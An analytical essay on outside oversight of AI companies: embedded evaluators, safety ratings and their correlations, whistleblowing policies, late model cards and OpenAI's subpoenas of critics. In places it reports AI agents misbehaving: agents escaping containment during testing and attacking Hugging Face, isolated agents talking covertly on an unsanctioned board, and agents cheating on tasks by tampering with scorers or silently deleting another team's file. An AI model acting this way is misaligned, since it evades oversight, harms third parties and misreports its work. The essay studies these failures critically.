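Assessors depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, two days after its president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord on September 29. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch (2026) with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, quotes both sides. Its writers help AI whistleblowers and strongly criticise OpenAI.

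OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they disputed this, OpenAI repeated the accusation on X and gave no further evidence.

In a letter, the three replied that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outside parties "outside the mandates of our jobs". Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni said he had worked with OpenAI's top executives and board to arrange an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning understandable to people. He said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she could still see an executive's email because of an IT error by OpenAI, and that she had opened it accidentally and reported it within minutes.

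Both sides could be partly right. An employee can have a mandate to work with an outside evaluator and still send it something the rules don't allow. OpenAI has not disclosed what information each person mishandled, who received it or which procedure they broke, so outsiders can't tell whether that happened. An employer may have legal or security reasons to keep such evidence private, but it may also have no further evidence. The three know what they did, but they have their reputations to defend.

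Koch et al. write that OpenAI reportedly fired people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators, which is a stronger claim than the record supports. OpenAI does not mention evaluators in its quoted statement. Balesni's account supports the claim, but Wang's is about an internal email, so the three cases may have little in common.

The dispute can reduce what employees tell outsiders even if OpenAI was right. Remaining employees know that the company dismissed someone who had been a contact for an outside investigation, but they don't know exactly what he is supposed to have done wrong. A cautious employee will tell the next assessor less. OpenAI's list of approved interviewees could help the people on it, because they know they may talk, but it discourages everyone else. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo with a worry, OpenAI will find out before the real conversation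 starts, and the people with the most serious complaints may be the least willing to accept that.

### Who pays, who edits and who can end it

Neither METR nor Transluce took payment for these assessments. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs and lending it equipment and workspace. This is a better arrangement than ordinary financial auditing, in which the company pays the auditor's fee. But an unpaid assessor can still depend on a company. METR uses access and free tokens from several AI companies for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, and an organisation that specialises in inside assessments can do little of its work if no company gives it access.

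METR acknowledged this pressure in its Anthropic report, noting that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Assessors may also be offered jobs by the companies they assess, even when everyone behaves properly. METR disclosed that a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

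The companies have a good deal of control over the evidence, though not over the conclusions. Bot Mutiny describes Anthropic's right to redact non-public information as unilateral. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls similar terms "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the group's agreement with OpenAI. Such rights stop a company from quietly turning a critical report into a reassuring one. Readers learn that something is missing and roughly how much it matters, although they still can't judge it for themselves.

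A company can also stop an inquiry before it produces a finding. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. Outsiders could not answer the same kind of question about OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power. METR got much closer to an answer than any other outsider had.

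Either company can get rid of an awkward assessor without canceling an agreement. Transluce's pilot ends after six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

So far, METR's dependence on access has not stopped it from criticising Anthropic. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its own report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic risk report and wrote that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its employees, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months later. This is good evidence that METR could criticise Anthropic without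 losing access, but it doesn't show how OpenAI would respond to criticism, or how Anthropic would respond to a finding that a model was too dangerous to use.

### From invited guests to auditors

Several proposals would make these arrangements more like audits in other industries. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify and report on publicly. This would help with the vague wording that SaferAI found in so many frameworks, since a company would have to state its claims precisely enough to be tested. But a developer that chooses its own claims could leave out the most doubtful ones. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

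The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. If other assessors do the same, readers could compare what each company allowed, and a watchdog could score companies on the access they give. METR's work at Anthropic supports the call for inside audits in *Frontier AI Auditing*, but suggests that a single auditor is not enough. A second team with the same access could check METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence without the company having to publish that evidence.

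The White House accord is less demanding. One of its four commitments, as Koch and colleagues describe it, is that each company will partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is much weaker than legally binding. The signatories' deadline of December 31, 2026 is for hiring the auditors, not for finishing the audits.

A company could probably meet the commitment with a short, narrow assessment whose terms it wrote itself. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that OpenAI's programme satisfied the accord, even though it fell short of Altman's pledge. Koch and co-authors object that under any voluntary system a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. Anthropic's case partly contradicts this, since METR published findings that Anthropic had stated less clearly in public. But Anthropic had agreed to give METR access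 and could refuse next time.

On January 1, outsiders will be able to check whether all six companies have named an auditor. It will take longer to learn what the auditors are allowed to see, and longer still to learn what they found. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI, for example, will not end until mid-January.

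## Where the ratings agree and what they miss

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both published ratings on July 17, 2025, four days after AI Lab Watch updated its scorecard. Because the three watchdogs judged the same five companies at nearly the same time using different methods, their scores give some idea of how much a company's safety rating depends on who grades it.

| Company | SaferAI | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch |
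|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% (1st) | 2.64 (1st) | 27% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 2.10 (2nd) | 17% (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 1.76 (3rd) | 21% (2nd) |
| Meta | 22% (3rd) | 1.06 (5th) | 5% (4th) |
| xAI | 18% (5th) | 1.23 (4th) | 3% (5th) |

### A rank correlation of 0.7

The three scales can't be compared directly, but the rankings can be compared using Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, which measures how similar two rankings are. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated.

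To compare SaferAI with the Index, take the difference between each company's two ranks, square it and add up the squares. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the same rank in both, so they add nothing. Google DeepMind and xAI each move by one place and add 1 apiece. Meta moves by two places and adds 4. The squares add up to 6, and for *n* companies the coefficient is:

1 − (6 × sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 6) / (5 × 24) = 0.7

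The agreement looks fairly strong, but five companies are too few to prove much. Of the 120 ways to rank them, 14 would match SaferAI's ranking at least this well, so a random ranking would do so about 12% of the time.

The coefficient is also sensitive to small differences in score. SaferAI put Meta only two points ahead of Google DeepMind, and if those two had swapped places, the coefficient would have been 0.9. All the agreement comes from Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, and for the other three companies alone, the coefficient is −0.5.

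AI Lab Watch's ranking correlates with SaferAI's at 0.7 and with the Index's at 0.8. All three watchdogs put Anthropic first and xAI last or next to last, but the numbers don't support much of a conclusion beyond that.

### Why Meta came third and fifth

Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's rating because of how the two companies worded their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the revised edition of SaferAI's paper, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain that Meta made more explicit commitments to modelling risks and monitoring its models after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

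Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024, when SaferAI still counted research and system cards, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Google DeepMind responded that the new rating left out some of its safety work, which SaferAI had excluded on purpose.

The Index ranked Meta below even xAI, for reasons that have little to do with safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute published unrounded domain scores in that edition, so the gap is easy to trace:

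| Domain | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Current harms | 1.65 | 1.50 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Existential safety | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Governance and accountability | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| Information sharing | 1.00 | 2.30 |

Meta matched or beat xAI in four of the six domains, by a combined 1.25 points, but trailed it by 2.3 points in the other two, governance and information sharing. The reviewers marked Meta down for lobbying against AI safety laws, for past retaliation against employees who raised concerns, and for its leaders' publicly playing down extreme risks. They credited xAI for Elon Musk's support of a California safety bill and for publishing its system prompts, the standing instructions that steer a chatbot. Unlike Meta, xAI had also returned the Institute's questionnaire. SaferAI read only the frameworks, so it could not have taken any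 of this into account.

### How much the Index borrowed from SaferAI

The Institute's reviewers worked from SaferAI's analysis when they scored the safety frameworks domain, which is a sixth of the overall score, so this borrowing could have produced the agreement between the two ratings. Without that domain, the averages would be 2.74 for Anthropic, 2.11 for OpenAI, 1.81 for Google DeepMind, 1.18 for xAI and 0.97 for Meta. The order stays the same, so the coefficient is still 0.7 and the borrowing did not produce it.

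The reviewers also reached their own conclusions from SaferAI's evidence. They gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI the same score for their frameworks, which the Institute attributes to the reviewers' choice of weights. One reviewer gave more weight to risk treatment and governance, reasoning that understanding a risk is no use if nobody has the power to act on it. That choice alone could reverse SaferAI's order, since Google DeepMind averages 19% on those two dimensions and Meta 17.5% in the revised edition of SaferAI's paper.

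A more serious problem is that all three watchdogs relied heavily on the same public documents. If a company leaves a bad test result out of its system card, all three will miss it, and their agreement will make the card look more reliable than it is.

Comparing ratings can also help readers check whether a rater is impartial, but only if someone else has rated the same company. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's safety framework, which SaferAI then ranked third out of twelve. G42 may deserve that rank, and SaferAI did rank Anthropic and OpenAI higher. But neither the Index nor AI Lab Watch covers G42, so readers can't compare SaferAI's rating with theirs.

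### Promises kept and facts disclosed

Two academic studies cover more companies. In one, Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments, searching for evidence by hand and with an AI search tool. The whole team settled the 117 cases where the two scorers disagreed.

The 16 companies met an average of 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI met 25 (83%), Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22, and Amazon and Meta 20 each. OpenAI's one-indicator lead over Anthropic means very little. xAI never signed the commitments. The top six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

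Four of the 30 indicators concern a promise to label AI-generated sound and images. The eight companies that made no models for generating either received full marks on these indicators, which raised each of their scores by 13 percentage points.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition found, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it. The researchers asked companies to submit reports about themselves, and gathered the evidence for the six that did not, including Anthropic and xAI.

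Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in the project's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14. The average fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators and raised the standard for several. But only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, and some also stopped publishing facts they had disclosed earlier.

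The Transparency Index ranked the five companies in the July comparison in the same order as AI Lab Watch: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI. Yet Stein-Perlman was scoring efforts to prevent extreme risks, while the Index gives points for disclosures such as how much water a training run used. One explanation is that ratings based on public documents partly measure openness, whatever their stated subject. Another is that careful companies tend to be open. Five companies are too few to tell which is right.

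Wang and colleagues modelled their scoring on the Transparency Index, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both studies. Klyman joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues say that they had finalised the scores by then, that he took no further part, and that Bommasani reviewed his contributions independently. These precautions are sensible, but his move shows that the labs can hire the people who rate them, not only their critics.

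### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have faced a similar problem for longer. Several agencies sell ratings of how well companies perform on environmental, social and governance issues, and the ratings often conflict. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six agencies and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71. They traced the differences to three causes:

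- **Scope:** the agencies rate different things. One might include lobbying while another leaves it out.
- **Measurement:** they rate the same thing using different indicators.
- **Weight:** they disagree about how much each thing matters.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%.

The same calculation would not work for the AI ratings, which cover too few companies and, in the Index's case, come without scores for individual indicators. But the three causes help classify the disagreements. Differences in scope mostly explain Meta's drop from third to fifth, and the gap between IBM's score of 95 for transparency and its 53% on the White House commitments. These results don't contradict each other, and a reader can choose the rating that covers what they care about.

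Differences in measurement cause more trouble, because the raters seem to be answering the same question. Wang and colleagues gave both Anthropic and OpenAI two of the three points for protecting model weights, while Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch gave them 3% and 0% for security. The scores differ because Wang and colleagues wanted evidence of basic measures such as access controls, whereas Stein-Perlman wanted preparation against the world's best hackers. A reader who didn't check these criteria would get opposite impressions of the companies' security from the two ratings.

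The ratings also disagree on openness. The Institute's reviewers scored xAI far above Meta on information sharing in July 2025, but that December the Transparency Index gave xAI 14 points and Meta about 30. Some of the disagreement may arise because xAI answered the Institute's questionnaire but sent no report to the Transparency Index.

The clearest disagreement about weight is over safety frameworks. SaferAI rated Meta's above Google DeepMind's, but the Institute's panel, which started from SaferAI's evidence, did not. Readers often attack a rating's weights because they are easy to see and look arbitrary. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's results suggest that readers should usually look first at what the rater counted as evidence.

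The three economists also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thought well of a company in one category tended to score it higher in others. An Index reviewer who grades Anthropic in several domains, or a researcher who works alone, could easily do the same. The Institute could test for this by having some reviewers grade evidence with the company's name removed, although many would probably recognise the company anyway.

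### The Index and the attack on Hugging Face

One incident has tested the ratings. The Future of Life Institute released its summer 2026 edition in early July and named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment, for its broad set of tests and its work with various outside testers. Axios reported on the new grades on July 7. The same day, OpenAI launched the test runs that led to the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

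The grade was not necessarily worthless. OpenAI's leading grade was only a C+, and the Institute had stopped collecting evidence on June 3. None of the six risk assessment indicators covers whether a model could escape while OpenAI was testing it. The closest indicator, on monitoring and controlling models inside the company, falls under existential safety, where OpenAI got a D+.

The reviewers had also nearly identified the problem when they urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before staff began using a model widely. This was good advice, but it might not have prevented the attack, because the agents escaped during a test and a company that follows the advice still has to run tests.

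One incident also can't show that the ranking was wrong. Someone would have to count similar incidents in the same way at every company, and the counts would depend on what each company noticed and admitted, so a company that hid all of its incidents would look safer than one that reported a few. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only about a third of the more than 80 losses of control it later acknowledged to California.

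The coincidence does show that a company can lead its rivals in testing models for danger while its tests put other people at risk. A good grade for testing is weak evidence of good containment. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI to establish this and other facts about the agents' behaviour. The Institute's reviewers had no comparable evidence. The Institute explained in its 2025 edition that its indicator for dangerous-ability tests focused on released models because companies disclosed too little about internal use.

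### Testing the models themselves

Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by testing released models instead of reading about them. Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests, on December 1, 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the program that scores its work or reaches its goal by crossing a boundary it should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, in which Gray Swan ran each variant five times. A model's score is the share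 of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 (from Musk's AI company) and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

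A company can't improve these figures by publishing a longer safety framework. The figures also show differences between a company's models, which a single company grade doesn't show. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a business choosing between them would learn much more from the tracker than from Google DeepMind's C in the Index.

But OpenAI's excellent result came only four months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. Both can be true because Gray Swan tested a finished product, while the attack involved agents still in testing. OpenAI may also have trained its newer models to cheat less. The tracker can't show how OpenAI's next unreleased model behaves or whether the company could contain it.

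Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the subject. A security company gains customers when businesses worry about what AI agents might do, and it benefits from the publicity a ranking brings. The tracker's list of updates also includes a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company is apparently scoring something of its own alongside other developers' models. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which is good practice but prevents readers from checking whether the questions are fair. It has an independence policy and publishes the data behind its charts. The 2025 AI Safety Index, another rating, used results from a contest on Gray Swan's platform as evidence about current harms.

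The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which doesn't sell security products, provides some support for the general finding. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its tests of what models can do. This makes it unlikely that Gray Swan invented a problem to sell a solution, though it doesn't confirm Gray Swan's ranking. Cheating also makes system cards harder to interpret, because a model that cheats on a hard task can look more capable than it is. Stein-Perlman worried about the opposite error, that weak testing made models look less capable than they were.

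### What outsiders can and cannot see

Outsiders can observe much more of some safety practices than of others. A rating can be no more reliable than the evidence for the practices it covers.

| Visibility | Practice | What outsiders can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Keeping a written promise to pause | Every published version of the promise | Why the company changed it |
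| Visible | Making a released model refuse dangerous requests | The model's answers to their own tests | How earlier versions behaved |
| Partly visible | Outside testing before release | Which testers the company names, and the results it publishes | Findings covered by the testers' confidentiality agreements |
| Partly visible | Protecting whistleblowers | The policy, if the company publishes it | Whether staff trust it enough to use it |
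| Invisible | Containing models during internal tests | Almost nothing, unless something goes wrong | Whether the barriers work and who is watching |
| Invisible | Protecting model weights from theft | The company's own description | Whether a skilled attacker could get in |

The watchdogs deal with practices that outsiders can't see in different ways, none of them satisfactory. The Future of Life Institute left out the security of model weights, while Wang and colleagues, SaferAI and Stein-Perlman scored it from what the companies had published. Readers can't tell from any of their results which company's weights would be hardest to steal.

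In July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies in the Index to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and the Institute recommended that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do the same. OpenAI had published its policy only after the press exposed the terms that silenced departing employees.

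## How companies respond to watchdogs

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, five months after Vox revealed its exit agreements. The timing doesn't prove that the criticism caused the change, because a company may have already planned a change or a new law may require it. Dates can only rule out criticism that came after the change.

### OpenAI's whistleblowing policy

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, says in *Call on AI Companies* that OpenAI published its policy only after public pressure over the exit agreements. OpenAI doesn't give this reason. On its page about the policy, OpenAI (2026) says it opened an anonymous reporting line for staff in April 2024, a month before the Vox story, so it had started improving internal reporting before the scandal. But the scandal is still the most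 likely reason OpenAI published its policy, because a company can run such a line without showing outsiders the rules, and no other frontier AI company had published its policy by then.

The first version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), was three pages long and listed AI safety alongside subjects like embezzlement and sexual harassment. AIWI assessed it with outside experts and sent OpenAI the results. In July 2025 AIWI, supported by more than 30 organisations and experts, including the Future of Life Institute, also asked all the frontier companies to publish their policies.

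OpenAI released a 13-page revision of its Raising Concerns Policy on January 12, 2026. The revision makes AI safety concerns a separate category, and OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days. The company will also check on the employee again 30 to 45 days after closing a retaliation case. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI counted 8 of its 13 recommendations as at least partly met, including three of the five it considered critical.

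AIWI may deserve only some of the credit for the revision. OpenAI told the group that it was already revising the policy when the assessment arrived. SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, had also taken effect eleven days before the revision came out, and the new policy refers to it. But the law doesn't fully explain the revision, because AIWI found no commitment in the new policy to several things the law requires, such as monthly updates for the person who reported a concern.

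The other companies received the same public appeal, so they offer a rough comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) recorded that November that xAI and Anthropic both said they had a policy but kept it private. Anthropic then published a policy on breaches of its safety framework, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes it as preparing to publish its whistleblowing policy. By late January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still published nothing. One company, which The Information did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. The appeal alone seems to have moved few companies, and OpenAI, which went furthest, acted after a scandal.

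### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, is better documented. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that Google had promised such reports to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit. The activist group PauseAI later set out the dates in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Together with press reports, they give this sequence:

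| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Google lets anyone use the model for free and publishes nothing about safety tests |
| April 2 | Google tells Fortune that a safety report is "forthcoming" |
| April 3 | Google's head of product for Gemini calls the release "experimental" |
| April 9 | Fortune reports the apparent breach of Google's promises |
| April 16 | Google publishes a short model card |
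| April 28 | Google expands the card to 17 pages and mentions outside testers without naming them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| August 29 | PauseAI publishes a letter from 60 UK lawmakers |

The model card came out four months before the lawmakers' letter, so the letter can't have prompted it. Fortune's article appeared a week before the card, but Google had already said a report was coming. Journalists' questions may have sped up its release. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool that February, according to TIME, so Google's delay was not unusual.

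PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timeline for publishing safety reports, and name the outside testers of each model and give the dates of their work. The letter now has 63 signatories, some of whom sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures rather than at Westminster. PauseAI's volunteers recruited support by emailing their MPs.

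In April, Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. When TIME asked about the letter, Google said it had given the model to the institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute had received it only after the public release. The timing was the one new fact the letter brought out. It made Google look worse, and no published document had mentioned it.

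Google accepted no fault, and its spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that the company was keeping its public commitments. The British government had applied little pressure of its own. In July a minister told Parliament that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). The following February, Google published a model card when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the lawmakers had wanted, but SB 53 was in force by then.

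Stein-Perlman didn't like the letter. He argued that Google had promised to report its models' capabilities publicly but had not said when, so a late report did not necessarily break the promise. He also thought a public launch was the wrong moment to focus on, because most of the risk comes from models companies use internally. He ranked Google third or better for publishing test results, far ahead of Meta and xAI.

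Another commenter replied that timing was not the main complaint. Google had promised to assess risks before deployment, considering outside evaluations where appropriate, and to explain how governments were involved. But it had given the UK institute no access before release and had refused to answer questions about it. Stein-Perlman apologised for criticising the letter without reading everything. He agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, but added that perhaps he just didn't care much about them.

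He was right to concede this, because the promise to explain governments' role was clear and Google had left the question unanswered for months. The attack on Hugging Face also supports his point about internal use. A company could meet all three of the letter's demands and still lose control of a model during testing. Another participant in the discussion warned that a launch-day deadline could lead companies to rush their tests, and preferred a deadline one month after release. Google would have missed that deadline by a few days if only the 17-page version counts.

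PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that his group targeted Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London. That is a sensible reason for a British campaign, but it makes the choice of target little evidence of which company behaved worst.

### xAI's framework and the legal calendar

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said it planned to release an updated version within three months. That same month, the Midas Project listed xAI among the companies that had not fully kept their Seoul promises, in the press release carried by the Journal of Cyber Policy. The three months passed without a new version. In July xAI released Grok 4, and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described the omission on the 17th, the day SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute published their poor ratings of the company.

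The framework and xAI's first model card appeared on August 20, about five weeks later. The timing suggests that the criticism worked, but signing the EU's Code of Practice gave xAI another reason to put its policies in writing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025) lists xAI among the companies that had signed by July 31.

The timing of xAI's later framework versions matches legal dates more closely than the watchdogs' publications. xAI (2025) dated the next version December 31, 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. In the June 30, 2026 version, xAI (2026) uses terms from the EU code and says so in a footnote. Criticism may have led xAI to publish the first framework some weeks or months earlier, but the law probably explains why xAI kept updating it.

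The watchdogs also did not get the framework they wanted. The February draft had included example thresholds for tests of dangerous abilities, and Grok 4's hacking results were well above them, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. The August version has no such thresholds. Stein-Perlman suggested an innocent explanation, that xAI may have decided the tests could no longer show that a model was safe.

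In the August framework, xAI also said its security was good enough to keep a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. On the day it published the framework, news broke that the company had accidentally made hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations public. A week later, Elon Musk said an engineer had taken the company's entire code repository. Both incidents make xAI's statement hard to believe, although neither was a theft of model weights.

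### What grading has not prevented

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened their promises to pause while the Future of Life Institute was regularly grading them. A pause could make a company lose its lead over competitors, whereas a whistleblowing policy or a model card mostly takes staff time and causes some embarrassment. In these episodes, companies gave in to pressure over what they published but took back a promise that could have stopped them from releasing a model.

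Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, sees more influence than this. He told Axios in July 2026 that the Institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He also argued that the companies must care, since more than half had answered the survey after showing little or no interest at first. Outsiders can't check whether the survey is affecting internal discussions. The share of companies that answered fell from 63% (five of eight) in the winter 2025 survey to 56% (five of nine) in the next one.

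A poor grade puts little pressure on a company that thinks it measures the wrong thing. Mistral, which got the lowest score, told Axios that the Index penalises companies that publish their model weights. It said that open models, which outsiders can study, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Some readers of AI Lab Watch had made a similar objection two years earlier.

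### Studies of ratings in other industries

*How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), by Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, is the best-known study of how companies react to bad ratings. It examined environmental ratings that the research firm KLD sold to investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. KLD had expanded its coverage, so many companies received their first rating for reasons unrelated to their recent conduct. Chatterji and Toffel tracked the toxic emissions that several hundred companies reported to the US government. Companies with poor first ratings later improved more than those with better ratings or none. The response was stronger in heavily regulated industries and where companies could improve cheaply.

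Both conditions match the AI episodes. Publishing a document is cheap, and companies published most reliably when a law was about to take effect.

Studies can easily overstate such effects, as research on restaurant grades shows. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that this result did not hold up with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, and admissions also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Crediting a watchdog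 with xAI's framework could be the same mistake.

Ratings can also make conduct worse. In the 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgeons' patients. David Dranove and colleagues reported in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) that surgeons and hospitals responded by choosing healthier patients for surgery, and that sicker patients fared worse. An AI company that leaves awkward survey questions blank similarly looks better without becoming safer.

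The comparison with AI has limits. Chatterji and Toffel could check the effect of KLD's ratings against emissions, which companies had to report by law, independently of the ratings. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how safely AI companies behave. A study of several hundred companies can also separate the effect of a rating from other influences far better than a comparison of nine. And KLD's customers could sell their shares in a badly rated company, while most of the people who read an AI safety grade have no stake to sell.

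### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can also put pressure on its critics. During its legal fight with Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included Encode, which had lobbied for SB 53, and the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, also received a subpoena.

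Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the full list of demands to Encode in *OpenAI #15*. Some were about Musk. OpenAI wanted any documents on whether he had helped found Encode, given it money or co-ordinated with it. Others went much further:

- the name of every funder, with the amounts and dates of their donations
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or any change to its structure
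- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI

The subpoena to Johnston asked for all the Midas Project's funding sources and all its documents on OpenAI's governance and restructuring, but did not mention SB 53. Johnston said the request amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

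OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company was defending itself against Musk and wanted to know whether competitors were funding or directing its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon called a subpoena a routine step when a third party enters a lawsuit. He said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate the request down. He also wrote that several groups had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, some of them "suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project".

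The explanation accounts for some of the demands. Musk was suing OpenAI and had tried to buy it, so OpenAI could reasonably ask whether he was funding groups that took his side. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise scathing about the subpoenas, thought the question about Musk's donations was fairly well framed. But the request for everything Encode had written about SB 53 had little to do with Musk. The Midas Project, by Johnston's account, had not filed anything in the case. Johnston had started the group in early 2024, months before OpenAI announced its restructuring, so it was hardly formed to help Musk fight the plan.

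Both men described the effects mainly as stress and lost time. Encode's Nathan Calvin said a sheriff's deputy served him at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Kwon replied that deputies often work part-time serving legal papers and that this one had phoned ahead. Encode had three full-time employees, and Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork in the weeks before two state attorneys general decided on the restructuring. He said he would have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him if it had simply asked.

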